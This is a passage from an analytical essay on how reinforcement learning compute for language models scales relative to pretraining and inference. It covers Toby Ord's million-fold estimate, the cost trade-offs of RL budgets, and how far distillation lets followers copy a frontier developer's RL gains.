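If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the share of problems that the original model can solve in many attempts limits pass@1 after RL. Pass@1 can still be far below that limit. Before RL, the Qwen3 model solved 76% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, though it may have guessed some of the answers. After RL on mathematics, its pass@1 was 33%. Yue and colleagues found similarly large gaps with all six RL algorithms they tried. A developer could therefore spend much more on RL, or find a better algorithm, before reaching the limit. To go beyond it, the developer would need a better starting model or outside help such as distillation, which widened the range of problems a model could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests. On this reading, a very large RL budget gives a developer a lead on hard problems only when combined with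 very good pretraining.

If RL can also turn rare successes into dependable skills, a larger budget lets a developer train on harder problems. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 1,000 rollouts to find its first success, which would cost about $40 at R1-Zero's 4 cents per rollout. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the first success costs about $4,000, and long tasks with tools would cost more. A frontier developer could pay this for many problems, while a follower could pay it for only a few. Money would therefore give the frontier developer a real advantage, although maintaining it would become more expensive with each step in difficulty. Later successes would be cheaper than the first, because RL raises their probability.

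The evidence from 2026 supports a limited version of this second reading. RL can make some very rare successes common, but it can also reinforce mistakes and discard methods that worked. More rollouts alone may not fix that, since the same training that uncovered correct moves in the chess models also made wrong ones more likely. The choice between pretraining and RL also depends on what the model is for. A developer who can check many candidate answers automatically, as with proofs or programs, can benefit from a high pass@k and may do better spending more on pretraining. Someone who needs the first answer to be right has more reason to spend on RL.

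## Estimates from developers' charts that RL scales far worse than pretraining

In the chess experiments, a tenfold increase in RL compute produced between a quarter and two fifths of the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Only frontier developers could afford such experiments on their largest models, and they publish little about their training. Ord therefore estimated the relative gains from charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. His October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which he later revised as an Oxford preprint, concludes that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

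He compares RL with inference compute on OpenAI's charts, then uses older studies to convert inference compute into pretraining compute. The comparison holds up fairly well for competition maths. The conversion is much less certain, and one of the studies he cites implies a figure of about 50,000 instead of 1,000,000.

### Reading the o1 and o3 charts

*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, has two charts of the model's pass@1 on AIME. One plots it against training compute, which Ord takes to mean RL compute, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. Ord inferred from the tick marks that each axis covers a factor of 100, and his preprint reproduces a later version of the chart whose relative numbers confirm this.

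Over that range, more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line looks half as steep. Because compute is on a logarithmic axis, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so the multiplier on compute has to be squared. Ord concludes that 10,000 times more RL compute gives about the same gain as 100 times more inference compute, and that a tenfold increase in RL compute matches about a threefold increase in inference compute.

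Another chart, from the launch of o3, covers a wider range on a different version of AIME. The score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases tenfold three times for o1 and once more for o3.

Percentage points are a doubtful unit for comparing these slopes. The RL scores on the o1 chart stay in the middle of the range, where S-curves are steepest, while the inference scores extend into the flatter parts. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, allow for this:

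| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase | Odds multiplied per tenfold increase by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% → 80% | 30 | 4.0 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% → 66% | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% → 88% | 15.5 | 2.1 |

A tenfold increase in inference compute quadrupled the odds of solving a problem, and a tenfold increase in RL compute doubled them. The inference slope is therefore twice the RL slope in log-odds, so the gap isn't an artefact of using percentages. In percentage points, the ratio on the o1 chart is 1.8, and going from 20% to 80% along the RL line would take about 4,300 times more compute. The o3 chart gives 4,500 to 7,400, depending on the unit. Ord's 10,000 is a round number at the high end of these estimates.

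The estimate is sensitive to how accurately he read the chart. If the RL scores on the o1 chart were 30% and 69%, the odds would imply a factor of about 2,300. If they were 36% and 63%, it would be about 100,000. The o3 chart is a useful check because small reading errors matter less over its longer range, and it points to much the same slope.

### What the charts leave open

The comparison of slopes uses only ratios, so the missing absolute numbers don't affect it. But a developer can't tell from the slopes alone which increase is cheaper. A comment on *o1 a technical primer* says the two axes of the o1 chart probably cover very different amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on each answer.

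Changes between models are a bigger problem. Epoch AI argues that the axis shows RL compute alone, so the o1 points probably come from successive stages of RL on one pretrained model. But o3 may have had a better starting model, better training tasks or a better recipe as well as more RL compute. Any of these improvements would make the RL compute look more productive than it was, so the true slope could be even lower than the one Ord measured.

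All the RL curves Ord uses are for AIME. For other tests, he compares how many reasoning tokens successive models need to reach the same score. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many as o3, which is consistent with his estimate that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and on the science test GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. Ord says this would be consistent with GPT-5 having used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but he has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't be used to test his estimate.

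Other companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, which Ord takes as a sign that none of them had found a notably better way to scale RL. This is weak evidence, because two companies can reach the same score with very different budgets, and these companies don't publish theirs.

The inference slope also varies more than the calculation implies. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had much the same slope on another version of AIME, as did several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. But Ord acknowledges that for some combinations of model, method and test, scores level off before 80% or improve more slowly. RL would compare less badly with inference in those cases.

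### From inference to pretraining

Ord then expresses the result in GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. He cites two sources for the claim that matching such an increase would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many, so he concludes that it would take six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

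One of those sources, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), studied programs that play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself and uses a tree search to look ahead. He then had the networks play with search sizes from 1 position to 512. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength.

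Two tenfold increases in training compute would therefore replace a $15^2 = 225$-fold increase in inference compute, well short of 1,000-fold. If the equivalent increase in RL compute is the square of the inference increase, it is about 50,000-fold.

The other source is *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Villalobos and Atkinson. They expect that, for tasks that involve sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute would reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. Ord's figure is the top of that range, and the bottom would give a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000,000.

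More recently, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped reasoning models by training compute and compared how many tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The group with about a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the other needed 111,300. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (tenfold steps), but the ratio is 14.4, or only 1.16 orders of magnitude. That ratio is very close to Jones's 15. It also compares tokens rather than compute, and smaller models use less compute per token.

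| Exchange rate | Inference increase that matches 100 times more training | RL increase, if RL needs twice as many tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's assumption | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Jones, Hex | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, sequential reasoning | 100 to 1,000 times | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | about 630 times | about 400,000 times |
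| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | about 210 times | about 43,000 times |

The last column varies so much because the calculation squares any error. If a tenfold increase in training is worth $x$ tenfold increases in inference, the RL factor is $10^{4x}$, so raising $x$ by 0.1 multiplies the result by 2.5. Ord gave a wider range in an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where a tenfold increase in inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 tenfold increases in pretraining. That implies an RL factor from 10,000 to 100 million.

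The exchange rate between training and inference compute varies even within one game. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiments, a tenfold increase in training replaced a roughly 40-fold increase in inference compute for weak players. For strong players, replacing a 13-fold increase in inference took about 40 times more training, and near perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* similarly notes that the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. In Hex, the span never exceeded about 40-fold in training, which is less than one GPT generation.

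Jones's result also can't easily serve as an exchange rate for pretraining, because AlphaZero has no pretraining on human text or games, so his training compute is itself a form of RL compute. In effect, he found that RL in Hex was slightly more effective than inference compute per tenfold increase, whereas Ord finds that RL for language models is half as effective as inference. Hex suits RL far better than most work does, since the program can generate unlimited games against an opponent of its own strength and learn from moves that its search has improved. But the result shows that RL doesn't always scale worse than inference.

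Finally, the chain of comparisons uses different tasks at each step. It compares RL with inference on competition maths, but inference with training on games, programming and other tests. A new GPT generation also brings broader factual knowledge, which thinking for longer can't supply. For this reason, Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates exclude tasks that need specific facts. So "a GPT generation's worth" of RL may not correspond to any single quantity.

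### The ratio behind the million

Most of the difference between Ord's factor of 1,000,000 and the chess results comes from how Ord presents it. If six tenfold increases in RL compute match two in pretraining compute, each tenfold increase in RL is worth a third of one in pretraining. With Jones's exchange rate, it is worth a little over two fifths. The chess experiments gave a quarter to two fifths. They used tiny models trained on one game, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but Ord's estimate is not an outlier.

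If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, the same ratio determines how a developer should divide its compute between them. By the rule from the chess section, a ratio of one third means RL should get 25%, and Jones's exchange rate would make it about 30%. Taken at face value, Ord's estimate suggests that frontier developers should keep devoting a lot of compute to RL, but less than the half of training compute that xAI appeared to give it for Grok 4.

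The large number does matter for Ord's argument about cost. Tenfold increases in RL compute added little to the cost of training when RL was a small part of training compute. If the increase from o1 to o3 gave the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer, it was well worth the money for a company with many users. Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about 1,000,000-fold by late 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled.

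Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, developers can no longer scale it up much without a large increase in total training compute. A further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and a further 1,000,000-fold increase multiplies it by about 500,000. Ord illustrates the larger increase by saying that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs behind Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each, then use five years of the world's electricity production to train the model.

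This conclusion stands despite the weaknesses in the exchange rate. A factor of 50,000 would increase total compute 25,000-fold, and a factor of 10,000 would still increase it 5,000-fold. No company could pay for either. If the slopes on OpenAI's charts continue to hold and recipes don't improve, RL alone can't produce another GPT generation.

But a developer doesn't need to get a whole generation's improvement from RL. In his essay, Ord predicted that scaling RL another tenfold would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which cheap scaling would end. In the preprint, he allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or 100-fold increase. He also softens the closing warning, from saying that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to saying that they "may be losing" it. The Oxford archive lists the preprint as not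 peer reviewed.

### Whether RL and inference are substitutes

Ord's essay compares RL and inference as two ways to reach the same score. The most important reply is that a model without RL often can't make good use of more inference. One reader asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4 would match the finished one if it could think for 100 times longer. If extra thinking stops helping beyond a certain score, and RL raises that score, then no amount of inference can replace the RL.

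Ord agreed that RL has this effect and made it part of his argument. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, which he thinks was probably its base model. At the same number of tokens, the older model scored only slightly below the newer one's trend line. Most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the older model could not use productively. The developer pays for RL once, he argues, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. RL therefore doesn't spare developers from rising inference costs, though some people had hoped it would.

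Both can be right, but this weakens the 10,000-to-100 comparison. The inference slope comes from a model that had already gone through RL, so some of the gain it shows is due to the training that made long reasoning possible. Conversely, if o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the improvement on the training chart includes the benefit of extra inference. The charts can't separate the two effects, which would require scores at a fixed number of tokens for each stage of training.

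Ruiloba Portilla's data support the view that a developer needs both training compute and inference compute. In every period he examined, scores stopped improving once models used more than a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. However, he counted all training compute together, so we can't tell from his results how much of the higher scores came from RL. He also didn't control for other differences between the models.

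### Why the slope might be low

Ord suggests that the poor scaling fits his separate argument about how little information each rollout provides. A reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage wouldn't explain the lower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn each bit, its line would move to the right on a logarithmic chart but stay just as steep. For the slope to be lower, that ratio would have to grow as training continues. Ord accepted that his theoretical argument doesn't quite explain the slope.

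Longer rollouts could make the handicap grow. Ord noted that R1-Zero's average response lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If each step costs an amount proportional to its number $s$, total compute grows with its square:

$$C \propto s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C$$

A developer that uses 100 times more compute then gets only ten times as many steps. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. This would explain a factor of two between RL and pretraining, but not Ord's factor of three. The explanation also assumes that the model learns no more from a step with long rollouts than from one with short rollouts. That is uncertain, because longer reasoning lets the model solve harder problems and learn from them.

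If this explanation is right, developers could raise the slope by penalising long answers or limiting their length, so that the same compute covered more steps. The same reader suggested that a shortage of training problems also lowered the slope. While RL was cheap, companies could increase compute much more easily than they could create new problems, so models would have trained too often on the old ones. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers have more reason to pay for new problems. He guessed that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would be worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute, instead of three times.

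That is a guess, not a measurement, but the correction from Jones's exchange rate moves the ratio in the same direction, from 3 to about 2.4.

### Why controlled runs look much steeper

The charts seem to conflict with the controlled runs by Khatri and colleagues. Their sigmoidal law can describe OpenAI's results too. With a starting score of 0 and a ceiling of 1, it reduces to

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

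The left side is the odds of success, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by $10^B$, where $B$ is the efficiency exponent. On the o1 chart, a tenfold increase doubled the odds, so $B$ is about 0.30. The o3 chart gives 0.33. In the 16,000-GPU-hour runs of ScaleRL and its variants, $B$ was around 2.

A run with an exponent of 1.92 needs about ten times more compute to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain, while a run with an exponent of 0.30 would need about 2.3 million times more. Changing the assumed start and ceiling doesn't close the gap. If o1 had started at 10% with a ceiling of 95%, its exponent would still be only about 0.36.

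But the exponent measures how fast a run covers the distance between its start and its ceiling, so a run with a short distance to cover can have a high exponent without improving quickly. The earlier example with an exponent of 2 had an exponent nearly seven times as high as the o1 chart's, but at its steepest it gained about 35 points per tenfold increase in compute, roughly twice the o1 chart's 16.5. It then stopped at 60%, while OpenAI's models continued to 88%.

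The two also measure different kinds of progress. Khatri and colleagues tested each model on problems much like those it trained on, and the fit to their longest run covers a 33-fold range of compute, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's charts show scores on an outside exam over a 10,000-fold range and combine results from two models. OpenAI could also have added new training tasks whenever the old ones stopped being useful.

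An example with invented numbers shows how steep curves can combine into a shallow one. Suppose a test has four equal groups of problems, and the model's score on each group rises from 0 to 100% along an S-curve with an exponent of 2. The groups differ only in difficulty, with midpoints at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute.

| RL compute | Easiest group | Second group | Third group | Hardest group | Whole test |
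|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 38% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 87% |

The score on the whole test rises almost linearly, by about 25 points with each tenfold increase. Fitting a single S-curve to the middle of that rise would give an exponent of about 0.44, even though every group has an exponent of 2. A controlled run on problems of similar difficulty would look like one of the middle columns, while the results of a frontier developer that keeps adding harder tasks would look more like the last column.

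The published charts don't show that this happened at OpenAI. The first three tenfold increases probably came from one model, so new models can't explain all of the difference, though new tasks might. But the example shows that an exponent of 2 in a controlled run isn't evidence against Ord's slope, and his slope isn't evidence that individual runs improve slowly. The controlled fits are more useful to a developer deciding whether to extend a run by a few days, while Ord's slope is closer to what a company needs to plan budgets across model generations.

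### Later curves from Meta and Microsoft

Two other developers have since published RL curves for their own models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also improved smoothly. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning.

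Pass@16 rose in Meta's model, whereas it stayed flat in the larger chess models. But Meta measured it on problems the model was training on, so the rise may partly reflect familiarity with those problems. The held-out curve is better evidence that the model learned something general, but it shows only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether RL widened the range of problems the model could solve.

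Meta's horizontal axis is also hard to compare with Ord's because it counts steps rather than operations or GPU-hours, and the compute used per step probably changed during the run. Meta's training rewards correct answers but penalises long thinking. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. A line that is straight when plotted against steps could therefore bend when plotted against compute. The drop in tokens also shows that rollouts don't have to keep getting longer as training continues, although the explanation based on R1-Zero assumes they do.

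Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports similar log-linear gains over thousands of steps. The company trained separate versions of a model with 35 billion active parameters for science and maths, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. It started RL from a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning. The published curves show pass@1 on AIME 2025, hard problems from the programming test LiveCodeBench, and SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems. They extend the evidence beyond maths to longer tasks with tools. Microsoft AI also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to sustain the long runs, so the gains may not come from RL alone.

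Both companies present these lines as good news, and the lines do show that long runs can stay stable without plateauing early. But Ord also starts from a log-linear law, so the shape of the lines doesn't contradict him. The disagreement is about the slope, and testing his estimate would require the compute behind each point and a matching line for pretraining. On AIME 2025, the line also can't stay straight for much longer, because Microsoft's finished model scores 97.0% and further RL can add at most three percentage points.

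## What a larger RL budget is worth, and how much of it can be copied

If a frontier developer uses a hundred times as much RL compute as a follower, the fitted laws imply a lead of 1 to 35 percentage points on a test, depending on the curve and the starting models. The follower may be able to catch up without matching that budget, either by letting its model think for longer or by training it on the stronger model's outputs. Experiments suggest that longer thinking works only within limits, while training on outputs can sometimes use a small fraction of the compute to reproduce what RL taught a model.

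### The size of the lead

The figures in this table are calculations from fitted curves, not observations of two competing developers.

| Curve | Follower's score | Score with 100 times more RL compute | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, follower at 4 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 58.2% | 60.0% | 1.8 points |
| S-curve, follower at $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 45.0% | 60.0% | 15 points |
| S-curve, follower at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 30.3% | 59.7% | 29 points |
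| Power law in failures | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| Log-linear law, slope from the o1 chart | 33% | 66% | 33 points |
| Joint law, same starting model | 23% | 43% | 20 points |
| Joint law, follower has the worse starting model | 8% | 43% | 35 points |
| Joint law, follower has the better starting model | 23% | 24% | 1 point |

The S-curve is the earlier example with a starting score of 0.30, a ceiling of 0.60 and an exponent of 2. How far along this curve the follower is matters more than the ratio between the budgets. A follower that reaches 4 times the midpoint compute, which is about 10,000 GPU-hours in the standard ScaleRL run, can never be more than 1.8 points behind a developer using the same recipe. But a developer with a hundred times the budget wouldn't spend it all on the same recipe. In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, longer reasoning or larger batches raised the ceiling by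 3.5 points, and a larger model raised it by 10.

The power-law row uses the exponent fitted to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The log-linear row uses the slope that Ord read off OpenAI's o1 chart, where the scores were in the middle of their range. Based on the same chart, the follower could recover those 33 points with about 10 times more inference compute per query.

For the joint law from the chess experiments, the larger budget is the reference budget of $10^{20}$ operations. The better starting model has a pretraining loss of 0.45 and the worse one a loss of 0.50. The slopes, 10 and 8 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, are invented. In the last row, better pretraining makes up for nearly all of a hundredfold disadvantage in RL compute.

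### When more RL pays for itself

A larger RL budget can be worth its cost even if it doesn't give the developer a lead over rivals. For example, if more RL makes a model cheaper to run, the developer saves money even if every rival saves as much, although competition may force it to pass much of the saving on to customers.

By Ord's estimate, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves scores about as much as tripling the tokens in every answer. A developer content with its current scores could therefore use ten times more RL to cut its inference costs by two thirds. Let $P$ be the cost of pretraining, and suppose that RL already costs $P$ as well. The extra RL then costs $9P$. If answering queries would otherwise cost $I$ over the model's lifetime, the investment pays when

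$$\tfrac{2}{3}I > 9P \quad\Rightarrow\quad I > 13.5P$$

If inference would cost exactly $13.5P$ without the extra RL, training and inference together cost $15.5P$ with or without it. This threshold rises in proportion to what the developer already spends on RL. When RL cost 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase reduced the total cost if inference would otherwise have cost more than $0.135P$.

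A tenfold increase is arbitrary, though, and a smaller one can pay off at a lower $I$. At the same exchange rate, about four times as much RL halves inference costs. This costs an extra $3P$, so it pays off once $I$ exceeds $6P$. A developer with $I$ at $13.5P$ would save almost $4P$ net with a fourfold increase but only break even with a tenfold one.

If the number of tokens needed for a given score is inversely proportional to the square root of RL compute, which is close to Ord's estimate, the developer's total cost is $R + kR^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is RL spending, $k$ is a constant and the second term is inference spending. The developer minimizes this total by spending half as much on RL as on inference.

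Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, proposed a simpler rule in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that pretraining, RL and inference should each take about a third of the compute budget, because when one cost falls as another rises, their total is often lowest where the two are about equal. Patel suggested giving half to inference and half to the two training stages together, and Pope accepted this as equally valid. If the training half is split evenly, RL gets half as much as inference, which matches the square-root calculation. Pope stressed that his rule was a heuristic and that developers know more than he does about the returns to each stage.

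Pope's rough numbers put inference spending at about $1.5P$, far below $13.5P$. He guessed that a frontier model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, or about 200 trillion tokens. Patel had heard that pretraining uses 150 trillion. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as pretraining on one, but Pope assumed that generation uses the hardware only about 30% as efficiently, so the cost per token is roughly the same. These inputs are guesses and hearsay, but inference spending would have to be nine times this estimate for a tenfold increase in RL to pay for itself through savings alone. If RL already costs $P$, even a small increase would pay for itself this way only if $I$ exceeded $2P$.

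Two other factors make it harder to recoup the cost of extra RL. Pope pointed out that a developer may discard a model that turns out not to be at the frontier. If the chance of that is one half, the developer needs to plan for $27P$ of inference to break even on average. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls fast, as Epoch AI argues in its reply to Ord, which reduces the inference spending that extra RL could save.

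However, the calculation leaves out new revenue. Customers may pay for a model that can do work no earlier model could, and a developer that values RL mainly for this reason could rationally spend far more. Whether the revenue lasts depends on how soon a competitor can offer the same capability.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

A follower that makes up for a smaller RL budget with more inference pays extra for every query. Suppose it spends $2 million on RL and its rival spends $200 million. If the rival's model answers a question for 1 cent, the follower's model needs 10 cents' worth of inference to match it. After 2.2 billion questions, the extra 9 cents per question adds up to the $198 million the follower saved on RL. So using more inference in place of RL suits a follower that has few users or mainly uses the model itself, while a company with hundreds of millions of users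 would do better to pay for the RL.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that developers can increase inference compute only until the model costs too much to be useful. That limit depends on the task. If a person would charge $200 for a piece of work, a model that does it for $10 instead of $1 is still very cheap.

A more serious problem is that the follower's model may not be able to use the extra compute. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this with GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. On 366 competition problems, a vote among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 and barely improved on a single answer. The paper's explanation is that separate answers can't build on one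 another, whereas a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and R1 has other causes, since DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but isn't a reasoning model, scored 39.2% on AIME, but those causes don't explain why voting helped GPT-4o so little.

Voting helps more when a model is already good. It raised R1's own score from 79.8% to 86.7%. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka cites a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers report that its AIME 2026 score rises from 94.3% to 97.1% when it generates 32 attempts per problem and checks their main claims. This roughly halves the failures but takes more than 32 times the inference compute.

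RL also affects how much thinking a model can use. If a model's training rollouts never exceeded 100,000 tokens, will it benefit from a million? In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, Tillman (2026) calls gains beyond the compute per task seen in training "compute extrapolation". He measures these gains from a starting point $N$, chosen so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each. He describes the extrapolation by its ceiling, the multiple of $N$ at which extra compute stops helping, and its slope, which compares the gains beyond $N$ with those that the earlier trend would predict.

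The slope and the ceiling both affect the calculation above. Suppose the follower's model already uses $N$ per question. At a slope of 1, it can close the gap with about 10 times more compute, as on the o1 chart. At a slope of 0.5, it needs about 100 times more. With that lower slope and a ceiling of $20N$, it can recover only about three fifths of the 33 points, however much compute it uses. The follower could raise $N$ by training on longer rollouts, but those take more RL compute, which it was trying to avoid.

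Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 gained little from thinking beyond their training limits, and that developers began to master this kind of extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't publish how much compute each training task used. If he is right, a developer behind the frontier that uses an older training recipe can't assume that its model will improve as much with more inference compute as a frontier model does.

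METR (2026) also sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that would have been almost impossible for their predecessors at any cost. Where that happens, extra inference can't substitute for more RL. But METR's observation concerns whole models, so it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining.

### Distillation compared with RL

Distillation lets a follower improve the model itself. DeepSeek compared distillation with RL using the same open base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned another, without RL, on 800,000 examples it had produced with R1.

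| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which is reasonable for a follower because another company has already paid it.

Distillation's advantage over RL varies with the teacher and the RL recipe. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's distilled model led by 13.1 points on average, but Mistral found a lead of only 1.8 points in a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems. The resulting model consistently beat three open models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL on tens of thousands of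 problems. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, an RL-trained version of the same base model averaged 93.6% on a group of maths tests, compared with 91.4% for an R1-distilled version.

All of these students imitated finished solutions. The weakness of this method is that a student learns what to do after the teacher's steps, not after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollouts and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab used this rule in place of the usual advantage:

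$$\text{Adv}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t)$$

Here $\pi(x_t)$ is the probability that each model gives to token $x_t$ after the same preceding text. If the student gives a token a 40% chance and the teacher gives it 2%, the advantage is about −3, and the update makes the token less likely. If both models give the token the same probability, the advantage is zero. The teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes one parallel pass, and training can use unfinished rollouts.

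The lab was inspired by results that the Qwen team reported for an 8-billion-parameter model. RL raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, the lab raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that imitating more finished solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but it extrapolated the compute for imitation rather than completing that run.

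In its most direct test of copying, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on maths problems, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so the lab estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. A follower could therefore have made the copy with 1% to 2% of the original RL compute, which would almost entirely cancel a hundredfold advantage in RL compute.

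The lab's explanation is that RL spends most of its compute searching for strategies that work. The student can skip this search because it learns the final strategy from the teacher. A follower may not need many problems either. When the lab trained the student on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, it still came close to the teacher's AIME score.

But a 70-step RL run probably leaves a model close to where it started, and R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps. The test doesn't show that a follower could copy a much longer run with the same proportional saving in compute, especially into a different base model. The lab found that it needed much larger batches when the teacher's behaviour was further from the student's.

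### What transfers and what doesn't

A student could gain facts from its teacher, or learn to better use facts it already has. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with an artificial task. Each "fact" was a table of random digits that a model could only memorise. The skill was to combine several lookups in the right order. The students had learned to do this in a simple chain, where each step uses the previous result, but not in a branching calculation, where the model must store one result while it computes another.

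The researchers then taught extra facts to one teacher and branching to another, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the student. Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, students of the branching teacher solved an average of 79% of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% in a control group. Students of the teacher with extra facts answered only 13% of questions about those facts, and solved 0.5% of chains in which every step needed a new fact.

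Tang and Yang trace the failure to the training objective. The usual objective, reverse KL, weights errors by the student's own probabilities, so it discourages wrong digits that the student produces but does little to encourage a correct digit that the student almost never produces. Switching to forward KL, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, raised one student's accuracy on new facts from 11% to 54% and another's from 33% to 94%. The limit therefore comes from one popular method, not from distillation in general.

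The results on real mathematics were much weaker. The teacher scored 43.8% on 201 recent competition problems, and distillation raised the student from 17.4% to 23.9%, closing only a quarter of the gap. The student gained 13 problems, compared with 4 when the teacher had been trained on unrelated news questions. On questions about recent events, the student didn't improve at all, even though its teacher scored 84.6%. The teachers had learned from worked examples rather than through RL, so these experiments show what on-policy distillation can transfer but don't measure how much of an RL run it captures.

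If RL mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, as several of the earlier experiments suggest, the abilities it adds are the easiest kind to copy in this way. Knowledge from pretraining is harder to copy. A lead based on RL alone may therefore be less secure than one based on a better base model.

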